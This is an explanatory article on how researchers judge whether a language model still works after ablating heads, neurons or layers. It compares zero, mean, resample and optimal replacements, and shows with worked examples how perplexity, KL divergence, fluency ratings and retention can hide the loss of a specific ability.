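# What it should mean for a language model to still work after an ablation

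## Ablation and the usual signs that a model has survived it

An ablation removes or overwrites part of a trained neural network so that researchers can learn what the part does from what changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual reasoning, which is that a part's importance is the gap in performance between the full model and the same model with that part disabled. Studies of language models often report that there was hardly any gap and that the model "still works". The evidence is usually that its text reads well, or that its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, has barely changed. How much this evidence establishes depends on what the researchers measured and what they want to conclude.

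### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most current models are transformers, which keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as a stored representation of the token at that position, and each of a stack of layers then adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

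Each layer works in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them in a form equivalent to this:

- stream after attention = stream before + attention(stream before)
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP(stream after attention)

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head collects information from the vectors at some positions and adds it to the vector at another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly moves and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform that information or retrieve facts.

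These parts differ greatly in size. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Researchers also ablate directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers in a vector and need not belong to any single head or neuron.

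### One forward pass with a head overwritten

A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to output probabilities. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is" and a researcher ablates one head in layer 5 of a 12-layer model. Layers 1 to 4 run as usual. In layer 5, the researcher's program overwrites the chosen head's output just before it is added to the residual stream. The new value may be zeros, an average or the head's output on some other input, and the choice can change whether the model is judged to still work. The other heads in layer 5 add their outputs as usual. The layer's MLP block then reads a stream with one term altered, and so does every later layer. The weights of those later layers are unchanged, but their inputs are different, so their outputs change too.

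*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes zero ablation as a gate that multiplies each component's output by 1 or 0 at every token position before it enters the residual stream. The paper notes that zeroing a head removes both its direct contribution to the final prediction and whatever later layers would have done with that contribution. Later layers can also partly compensate for the missing output, which is one reason a model may look unharmed.

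The procedure for an MLP block is the same. To ablate a neuron, the program overwrites a single number inside the block. To ablate a whole layer, the program skips it and passes the stream on unchanged, as *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) does for one of its two models. Setting the stream to zero would be much more disruptive because it would erase everything the earlier layers had added to it.

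The exact point of intervention matters and is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited some existing code for zeroing a head and found that it acted too late. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the output projection, which mixes the results of all the heads, so it removed part of every head's contribution. If a model still works after this ablation, that doesn't show it can work without the head. Huang ran the faulty and correct versions on GPT-2 small with a simple copying task. The effects measured for each head were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

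### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token) )

If an intact model gives the three tokens of the text "the cat slept" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses in natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the perplexity is 4, which is what a model would get if it chose at random among four equally likely tokens each time. If an ablation lowers the probability of "slept" from 1/8 to 1/64 and leaves the other two unchanged, the average loss rises to 2.079 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

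Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that did occur. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before and after:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P is the intact model's distribution at one position, Q is the ablated model's, and the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. Suppose that at the second position the intact model gives "cat" 1/4, "dog" 1/2 and "man" 1/4, and the ablated model gives "cat" 1/4, "dog" 1/4 and "man" 1/2. The loss at this position is unchanged, because "cat" still has 1/4. But the KL divergence is 0.173, and the most probable word has changed from "dog" to "man". In practice researchers average the divergence over many positions.

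*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability metrics from distance metrics. Capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, score one model against an answer key or a text. Distance metrics compare a damaged model with the original. They include KL divergence and the share of flips, which are test answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model can differ greatly from the original and keep its accuracy if it gains as many right answers as it loses.

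### Three measurements that go by the name of fluency

The claim that an ablated model "remains fluent" can be based on any of three measurements, which differ in what produced the text and what scores it.

In one of them, the ablated model generates no text and only assigns probabilities to text that humans wrote. This gives ordinary perplexity, or the average loss it is computed from. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for instance, replaces the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measures how much the loss rises on 10,000 educational web documents.

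In another test, the ablated model generates text and a separate, undamaged model computes that text's perplexity. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that this reverses the roles of data and model. Ordinary perplexity averages −log R(text) over human text, where R is the model under test. Generative perplexity averages it over generated text, and R is the outside scorer. A low value means the text was predictable to the scorer, but a single phrase repeated over and over is also predictable.

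The remaining measurement is a rating of the output by a person or, more often, another language model. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses a rubric from 0 to 2 that instructs the judge to "score only the surface fluency", whether or not the response addresses the prompt. A judge prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also tells the judge not to penalise false claims. Under such instructions, a model that has lost its knowledge of geography should get full marks for a well-formed sentence that places Paris in Peru.

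Measures of fluency can disagree. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested methods for pushing models towards or away from a topic and found a rank correlation of 0 between an outside model's perplexity and judged fluency. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found strong agreement between these two measures for three models of a different design and almost none for a fourth. Neither paper is about ablation specifically, but a report that fluency survived an ablation should also state whose text was scored and who or what scored it.

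### Retention and the correction for chance

For tasks with right answers, the natural summary is retention, the ablated model's score divided by the intact model's. On multiple-choice questions this flatters the damaged model, because guessing earns points. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, subtract the chance level from both scores:

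retention = (a − k) / (a0 − k)

where a is the score after the intervention, a0 the intact score and k the score expected from guessing. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60% to 40%. The raw ratio is 40/60, or 67%. Chance is 25%, so the corrected figure is 15/35, or 43%. More than half of what the model could do beyond guessing has gone.

Other scores have the same problem. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a component as one minus the ratio of ablated to intact performance, which is one minus raw retention. If performance is measured by plain accuracy, the component in this example has a necessity of 33%, compared with 57% after the correction.

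The formula also has a weak spot. When the intact model scores close to chance, the denominator is tiny and the result means little, so a study should print the scores themselves along with the ratio. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for evaluating models, shows what happens otherwise. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with 20% pruning kept 0.411 of the original's score on 100 yes/no questions. The original's absolute score had not survived, and the authors warn that it may have been near chance, so nobody can now apply the correction. (On a crude check for repeated words, the same pruned model kept a perfect 1.000.)

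### What "it still works" may be meant to show

When a model still works after an ablation, researchers may conclude that the ablated component is unimportant, that the ablation damaged only one ability, or that the remaining parts are enough for a task. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

The broadest of these conclusions is that a component is unimportant, since that covers everything the component might do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early example from 2019, in which Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT, an older Google model, and found that most of its 144 heads contributed little. To support such a claim, the tests must include tasks that the component could plausibly serve, and the scores must have room to fall. Huang's GPT-2 small solved 0.0% of the arithmetic problems before any ablation, so its accuracy could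 not have fallen whichever head was removed. On the copying task it started at 99.5%, where an ablation can greatly reduce the model's confidence in the right word without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer changed on both tasks. Even when ablating one head has no measurable effect, a second head may be doing the same job.

To show that an ablation's damage is confined, researchers must show that the target ability falls and that other abilities hold. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to reduce stereotyping in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, without impairing its recognition of demographic groups from names. They zeroed selected features, which an auxiliary network had extracted from the model's activations. One ablation cut a measure of bias about professions by 6% while accuracy on names rose by 0.75%, but some of the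 ablations made bias worse on tasks about education. Their evidence is of the right type because they measured both abilities, and a drop on the target task alone may just reflect general damage. Li and Subramani compared sets of heads and MLP blocks that a standard attribution method had picked out for six tasks. On average, ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set.

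The claim that the remaining parts suffice is narrower, since it covers only those parts and one task. Researchers can test it directly by overwriting the ablated part, running the task and reporting the score. A good score doesn't show that the part was idle in the intact model, because other parts may have compensated for its loss. The claim is much harder to meet when researchers overwrite nearly everything except a small circuit, a set of components that supposedly carries out the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

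### Why pruning and quantization are indirect evidence

Pruning and quantization make language models cheaper to run but also damage them. Pruning permanently deletes weights, neurons or whole layers, while quantization keeps the weights but stores them less precisely, using fewer bits. Engineers then check whether the compressed model still works, as interpretability researchers do after an ablation, and much of the best evidence on misleading measurements comes from this engineering work. Dutta and colleagues found that six quantization schemes changed average accuracy by no more than 2% while flipping up to 13.6% of answers. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that select the right option in a multiple-choice test but fail to produce the answer when they have to write it. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), perplexity clearly identified the quantized models that had become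 unusable, but did not reveal that the ability they had lost was defining rare words. These measurement problems don't depend on how the model was damaged, so they apply to ablation too.

The abilities that fail after compression may not be the ones that fail after ablation. The usual compression methods look for the parts whose removal does the least harm on a sample of text, whereas a researcher who ablates a head has often chosen it because it seems to matter. Compression also spreads the damage over much of the network, and developers may retrain a pruned model afterwards, giving it a chance to recover that an ablated model does not get.

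Wang and Bagci provide the best case for applying results from one kind of damage to another. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, random deletion of neurons, pruning and quantization. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage (median correlation 0.875). The order did not hold reliably for long answers, and under one quantization method it did not transfer from model to model. But none of the seven methods targeted a component because of its suspected function, and Wang and Bagci cite earlier work in which damage to particular components caused deficits that depended on the location. A model that can still add after losing a third of its weights to pruning may lose that ability when someone overwrites the few heads that carry the digits.

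## Choosing the replacement: zero, mean or resample

Researchers can replace an ablated head's output with zeros, an average, or the head's output on another input. All three remove the head's information about the current input, but the measured damage can differ greatly. In one test on GPT-2 small, zeroing the median component did nine times as much damage as replacing its output with the least harmful constant.

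### Five replacements

Write M(x) for the intact model's output on an input x, and h(x) for the value that a component takes on that input. M(x; h = v) is then the output when the program overwrites the component with the value v. In this notation, adapted from Li and Janson, the methods are:

- zero ablation: M(x; h = 0)
- mean ablation: M(x; h = m), where m is the average of h(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′
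- resample ablation: M(x; h = h(x′)), where x′ is a random input from the reference set
- paired-counterfactual ablation: M(x; h = h(π(x))), where π(x) is an input that matches x except in the detail under study
- optimal ablation: M(x; h = a*), where a* is the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task

Zero ablation needs only one run per test input. For mean ablation, the researcher first runs the intact model over the reference set and averages the component's outputs, then runs the test inputs with that average written in. Resampling needs a second, "donor" input for every test input. Researchers can conveniently supply donors by processing inputs in batches and shifting the component's stored outputs along the batch, so that each input receives those of another. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does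 this with batches of 25.

A counterfactual pair takes more thought to construct. GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", a task called indirect object identification. The paired prompt has the same wording but different names, so overwriting a component with its activation from that prompt removes its information about the original names and keeps most of the rest. For optimal ablation, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss.

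The names of these methods vary between papers. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), "random ablation" means replacing a head's output with the output of another head chosen at random. Resample ablation replaces it with the same head's output on a different input.

### A head with two outputs

Suppose a head outputs a single number a, which is 9 on inputs of class A and 11 on inputs of class B, and that the classes are equally common. The rest of the model converts a into 2(a − 10), the log-odds for B (the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's). On a class B input the log-odds are 2, so the model gives B a probability of 0.88 and its loss is 0.13. On a class A input the log-odds are −2, so the model gives A a probability of 0.88 and its loss is again 0.13.

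| Replacement for the head's output | Log-odds for B | Average loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | +2 for class B, −2 for class A | 0.13 | – |
| Mean (10) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Resampled (9 or 11) | +2 or −2 at random | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Zero | −20 | 10.00 | 9.87 |

With mean ablation, the model gives each class a probability of one half, so the loss is log 2. With resampling, the loss stays at 0.13 for the half of donors that come from the right class and is 2.13 for the rest. With zero ablation, the model gives class A a probability of almost 1 on every input, so the loss is close to 0 on class A and about 20 on class B.

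All three ablations delete the same information, because no replacement value depends on the current input's class. Accuracy is also the same, at 50%, if the model guesses when the probabilities are tied. But loss rises 17 times as much under zeroing as under mean ablation, entirely because of what the replacement adds.

The mean is not a normal value either, since this head produces only 9 or 11, never 10. Replacing a with 10 does little harm only because the log-odds are linear in a, so 10 gives no evidence for either class. Suppose instead that a later layer used only the squared distance between a and 10. That squared distance is 1 on every input, so it carries no information about the class, and replacing a with a constant 9 would change nothing. Mean ablation would set it to 0, a value the layer had never received, and might cause damage even though no information was lost. Resampling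 would keep it at 1 and cause no damage.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. In the first, deletion, later layers lose information about the current input that they would have used. In the second, which they call "spoofing", the replacement value inserts wrong information. This can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, as happens when a class B input receives a 9. The value can also conflict with what the remaining components have computed, and later layers may then produce activations unlike any that training prepared them for.

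Their example is a more extreme version of the two-class one. A model is completely certain of the right label for each of two inputs, and its answer depends entirely on one component. If the component's information were missing, the model ought to give each label a probability of one half, and the loss would be modest. If the program instead replaces the component's value with the one from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

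Researchers often object that zeroing pushes the model off-distribution, into internal states it never reaches on normal inputs. Li and Janson consider this criterion too blunt. The value of one neuron can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any overwrite creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Many of these combinations are harmless, because later layers respond to the new value just as they would to the old one. A resampled value can still mislead, even though the component does produce it. On this view, the test of a replacement is how later layers respond to it, and whether the value is familiar is only a rough guide to that.

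### Why an optimal constant gives the smallest loss gap

If a component's importance means how much deleting it hurts performance, the ideal replacement would insert as little as possible in its place. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on a task without the component, with every other part left as it is. Their loss gap is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's. They call an ablation "total" if the replacement value is independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total. Using a paired counterfactual is not, because the partner prompt depends on the original. Adding random noise to the component's output is not total either, because part of the signal remains.

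They then prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant. Let g(a) be the average loss over the task's inputs when the program writes in the constant a.

1. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so their losses are g(0) and g(m).
2. A resampled value varies, but it is independent of the input. For any particular value a, the inputs that receive it are therefore a fair sample of the task, and their average loss is g(a). The overall loss is the average of g(a) over the values drawn.
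3. By definition g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) cannot be smaller than g(a*).

In the two-class example, g(10) is 0.69, g(9) and g(11) are both 1.13, and g(0) is 10. The optimal constant is 10, which happens to be the mean. This constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacements do, so if another replacement has a larger loss gap, Li and Janson attribute the difference to misleading insertion.

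They measured this excess in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Paired counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with the paired counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

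By this reasoning, for the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing comes from the inserted zeros, and about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation comes from the inserted mean. The replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson consider the paired counterfactual the best of the earlier methods when a good one can be constructed, and zeroing ranks the components quite differently from it. The optimal and counterfactual gaps are close for the median component, but on average the counterfactual gap is more than eight times as large, so a minority of components must account for most of that difference.

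The definition is limited as a test of whether a model still works, partly because it compares the ablated model with the intact one rather than with the correct answers. If a component only adds errors, removing it produces a loss gap even though the model has improved. Li and Janson chose this comparison partly because a full set of predicted probabilities contains far more information per prompt than one correct token. They also acknowledge that they have no exact definition of importance, so counting only the smallest possible damage is a choice about what "importance" should mean.

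The fitted constant may still insert misleading information, because no constant is neutral if every value of a component strongly suggests some particular input. Fitting can also compensate too much, by bringing into use a route through the network that the intact model doesn't rely on. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many idle mechanisms. Gradient descent may also miss the best constant, in which case the true optimal gap is smaller than the one they report.

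A researcher who fits one replacement constant for arithmetic and another for grammar has tested two different ablated models. Even if each does well on its task, the results don't show that a single model without the component can do both. A task-specific mean has the same problem. To support a broad claim that the model still works, the researcher has to use the same replacement in every test.

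### Reference sets, token positions and random draws

Every method except zeroing needs a reference set of other inputs, and the results depend on which inputs it contains. An average over prompts from one task retains whatever those prompts have in common, while an average over general text does not. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, recommend matching the reference set to the test prompts in token position and template, the fixed wording around the parts that vary. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts from the task itself.

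They also computed a separate average for each token position, which caused a problem at the end of long prompts. If only one prompt in the set is 20 tokens long, the average at position 20 is that prompt's own value, so writing it back in deletes nothing. They fixed this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. In later experiments they used one constant for every position and set its starting value from positions after the ninth, because the earliest positions can behave unusually.

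The first position needs separate treatment. Li and Janson begin every prompt with the same padding token, so a component's value there never varies. Because attention heads may attend to this token when nothing in the text gives a strong signal, Li and Janson regard it as part of the architecture and leave it unchanged even when they zero everything else. Zeroing it too may do damage that doesn't come from losing information about the input.

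For heads, they intervene before the output projection, because a constant fitted after the projection could write in directions that the head cannot reach.

Resampling adds random variation. In the two-class example, a single draw gives a loss of either 0.13 or 2.13, with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 test inputs and one donor each, the standard error of the average is about 0.2, a fifth of the effect being measured. With 400 inputs it is 0.05. Researchers can reduce the standard error by using more inputs or several donors per input, and they should report both numbers.

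Donor prompts may also differ in length and wording from the test prompt. Li and Janson matched the lengths by cutting longer donors to their first tokens and padding shorter ones on the left. Resampling still did much more damage on the task with names than on a task with a single template. Prompts in the names task come from several templates, so a donor may differ from the test prompt at almost every position. In the single-template task, the model should complete prompts such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. A large resampling effect can therefore reflect mismatched sentences as well as the information the researcher meant to remove.

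### Agreement between zero and mean ablation

Some studies report that the choice of replacement hardly affected their results. It matters why, because two methods will give similar results if they insert nearly the same value.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena. Each phenomenon had 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those units and checked on the other half whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

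Zero and mean ablation produced almost the same pattern of accuracy losses across phenomena in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was lower in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 XL (0.541). Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain that mean activations in the five models that agreed had magnitudes of only about 0.00001 to 0.0001, whereas GPT-2's were often clearly different from zero. Mean ablation was therefore nearly the same as zero ablation in those five models, so the high correlations provide little evidence of how robust the findings are.

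Their averaging procedure may have contributed to the agreement with zeroing. As the paper describes it, the mean is taken over all units in all layers, at the last token of the grammatical sentences. Positive and negative values cancel in such an average, so it can be close to zero even if the averages of individual units are not. The usual form of mean ablation gives each unit its own average and might not have agreed with zeroing so well.

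A similar check on weights gave a similar result. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of models' weight matrices and compared the resulting text with the speech of people who have language disorders. For one model, Gemma-3-1B, they also replaced the weights with averages. The average of a whole matrix was 0.2% of the size of the weights it replaced, and the resulting KL divergence differed from that of zeroing by a median of about 2%. Averages taken along rows or columns of the matrix were less like zero, and the difference grew to about 17% and 55%.

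Other comparisons don't have this simple explanation. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies heads that move from one item in a sequence to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. Its appendix measures how much each behaviour contributes to such a head's usefulness. For effects that pass through later components, stepping through sequences accounted for 6.5% under mean ablation and 5.8% under resampling, while picking a larger number accounted for 12% and 11%. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar losses from zeroing and mean-ablating five heads that matter for mathematics.

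A simple precaution is to print the size of the mean next to the typical size of the component's output. If the mean is close to zero, mean ablation is not an independent check on zero ablation.

### Cases where the replacement changes the conclusion

The grammar study also shows that changing the replacement can weaken a finding even when the selected units' effect barely changes. Under zero ablation, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, and removing the same number of random units lowered it by 1.68. Under mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82. The gap between selected and random units shrank from about 6 points to about 2, so the random control has to be rerun whenever the replacement changes. Most of the shrinkage probably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, since the two methods gave nearly identical results in five of the models.

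Differences between replacement methods can also build up when researchers remove many components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for one task, keeping a component only if ablating it raises the KL divergence by more than a set threshold. When the task was completing three-letter acronyms, zeroing could shrink the model by about 20% before accuracy fell to zero. With mean ablation, a model 33% smaller still scored 100%, though it kept only two of its 144 attention heads along with all of its MLP blocks. Zeroing was also less consistent, since repeated runs with the same threshold gave models of different sizes and accuracies.

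GPT-2 small appears to need most of its components to complete an acronym when the rest are zeroed, but very few heads when the rest are replaced with their mean outputs. But the mean-ablated model still includes the average outputs of the other 142 heads. It also lacks most of the eight heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand as the acronym circuit. The paper suggests that some of those heads can be approximated by their average over task prompts, so they appear dispensable under mean ablation even though another method had marked them as important. Scores for whole circuits similarly depend on the ablation method.

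Park and colleagues had the opposite problem, because mean ablation did not distinguish two groups of heads that they expected to differ. They studied models trained to reason at length before answering, and compared "reasoning heads", which appeared in a circuit only after that training, with heads that appeared only in the original model's circuit. In a pilot, they mean-ablated five heads from each group in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on problems from American mathematics competitions. Each ablation reduced the score from about 60 to about 50.

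Park and colleagues attribute this to the reference set. Open-ended mathematical problems vary in length and content, so position 500 may fall in the planning of one solution and the final arithmetic of another. An average over such different moments may not be a sensible neutral value for any of them. They therefore used zeroing for their main experiments. They describe it as a deliberately aggressive test and treat a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

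The score did depend on which group of heads was zeroed, though not in the way the label "reasoning heads" would suggest. On the same competition problems, the same model scored 66.2 when intact. Zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score to 59.0, zeroing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0, and zeroing heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions lowered it to 0. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on one set of harder problems from 40.0 to 53.3.

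A decomposition in their appendix helps explain such disagreements. It treats a head's output as its average over prompts plus a deviation that depends on the current prompt. Mean ablation removes the deviation, and zeroing removes both parts. If two groups of heads do equal damage under a well-matched mean ablation but unequal damage under zeroing, the difference probably lies in the constant parts of their outputs. That difference might be real, but it is weak evidence about which heads process the problem at hand, so the greater contrast between groups is not in itself a reason to prefer zeroing.

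### Which question each replacement answers

The right replacement depends on whether the researcher wants to show that the model needs a component or can do without it. The optimal constant gives the lowest loss gap among total ablations, so a large gap under it is the best evidence that later layers needed the component's information. Survival is stronger evidence that the model can do without the component when the replacement is harsh. Zeroing is usually the harshest, but ablating the random units in the grammar study did more damage with the mean than with zero, so researchers have to check this for their own model. Each replacement also tests only one size of disturbance.

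Zeroing a component shows whether the rest of the network can produce a behaviour without any contribution from it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* calls this a clear test of necessity. Zeroing needs no reference set, gives the same ablated model for every task, and matches what happens when an engineer deletes a head. It also suits networks trained with dropout, which zeroes random parts of the network during training, because later layers have learned to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson warn that dropout also encourages components to duplicate one another's work, which makes the function of each one harder to find.

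The main objection to zeroing is that it removes a component's constant output along with any information the component carries. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), citing the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers may depend on that 100 even though it contains no information about the input. Zeroing the head could therefore severely impair the model, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head does something sophisticated.

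Mean ablation avoids this by leaving the constant in place. It shows whether the component's output has to vary from one prompt to the next. In the same paper, mean-ablating first-layer heads over 1,000 samples doubled the average squared error, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, in a model trained to continue number sequences. The authors concluded that these heads' outputs depend little on their inputs and that the heads are comparatively less useful. The first conclusion follows more directly than the second, since the model might fail without the constant that the heads supply.

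A mean taken over task prompts also preserves the task context in the ablated model. If every prompt in the reference set asks for a name, the average output may still contain a signal that a name should come next. This helps a researcher who wants to know which head distinguishes Mary from John, but it misleads one who wants to know whether the model could recognise the task without the head. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant replacement when the loss is squared error and the model's output depends linearly on the component, with a slope unrelated to the component's value. Language models are highly nonlinear, so in principle the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

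Resampling tests whether it matters that the component's value comes from the current input. Each replacement is a value the component produces on some other input, so it has a normal size and internal structure, unlike zero or the mean, which the component does not normally produce. But the replacement also inserts specific and often wrong information, and the model may fail because of it even if it would have worked with the component's information simply removed. A good score under resampling is therefore strong evidence that the task does not require the component's information, provided that the donor inputs differ from the test inputs in the respect that matters.

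Paired counterfactuals test something narrower, such as which components transmit the name or the year. Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, they insert fewer contradictions than a random donor. They also preserve the component's contribution to everything the two prompts share, including grammar and topic, so a model that still works after the replacement may still need the component. Many behaviours also have no suitable pairs. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" differ by one word, but the extra word shifts every later token by one position. The program would then write the value for "a" over the value for "city", and the researcher would measure the effect of the misalignment along with that of the negation.

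## What perplexity and fluency show and what they miss

The easiest ways to check an ablated model are to recompute its perplexity and to read some of its output. Either check will usually catch a model that has broken down, but both often miss the loss of a single ability, because perplexity averages over every token in a text and fluency concerns only how the text reads.

### How an average hides the loss of one ability

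Suppose that a fraction f of the tokens in a test text depend on some ability. An ablation raises the loss on each of those tokens by d nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) and leaves the other tokens alone. Over N tokens the total loss rises by f × N × d, so the average rises by f × d. Since perplexity is the exponential of the average loss,

new perplexity = old perplexity × exp(f × d)

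Suppose an ablation adds 4 nats of loss on 0.5% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Average loss then rises by only 0.02 nats, which takes perplexity from 8.00 to 8.16. But on the affected tokens, the probability of the right token falls by a factor of 55, for example from 80% to 1.5%, so the model has lost nearly all of its ability to predict them.

A 2% rise in perplexity is large enough to measure. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across independent tokens, a test on 100,000 tokens has a standard error of only about 0.0016 nats. The rise is harder to interpret. Perplexity would also rise to 8.16 if every token in the text became 2% less probable, which would hardly matter to anyone.

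Small gains on other tokens can hide even the 2% increase in perplexity. If the ablation also lowers the loss on the other 99.5% of tokens by 0.0201 nats each, roughly the effect of raising a probability from 50% to 51%, perplexity stays at 8.00. Dutta and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation in quantized models. The quantized model's per-token log-probabilities on Wikipedia text looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, so symmetric noise of any size leaves it unchanged, even though the generated text gets worse as the noise grows. They offer the noise as an analogy for compression, not an exact description.

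The fraction f depends on the test text, so the researcher's choice of text partly determines what perplexity can reveal. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 256 parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Jha deleted half of the experts in each layer, keeping those that contributed most on a sample made up mainly of code. Perplexity on new code rose by 2.1%, from 5.378 to 5.492, and the pruned model solved 89.6% of a set of programming problems, compared with 89.0% before pruning. Perplexity on general conversation rose by 131%, from 5.201 to 12.004, but someone who had tested only on code would have concluded that the deleted experts did nothing.

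### Scoring correct text and generating new text

Perplexity also misses errors that build up as the model writes. It is computed with teacher forcing, which scores the model's prediction of each token given the correct preceding text, even where the model would have chosen different tokens. When the model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of its input, so a mistake at step 20 can affect everything after it.

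Suppose an answer takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, the chance that all 200 succeed is 0.999^200, or 82%. If the probability per step falls to 0.99, that chance drops to 13%. Perplexity would barely change. If each additional failure adds 4 nats to the loss at that step, the average loss rises by 0.036 nats and perplexity by less than 4%.

This calculation oversimplifies by assuming that steps fail independently and that the model never recovers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the tokens on which a compressed model disagrees with the original tend to cluster. If errors also cluster, more answers will be free of them at the same average error rate, so the 13% would be too low. Models can also correct mistakes after feedback. When Jha showed each model the test that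 its program had failed and let it try once more, a version quantized to about 2 bits per weight caught up with the 8-bit version, scoring 86.0% against 85.8%.

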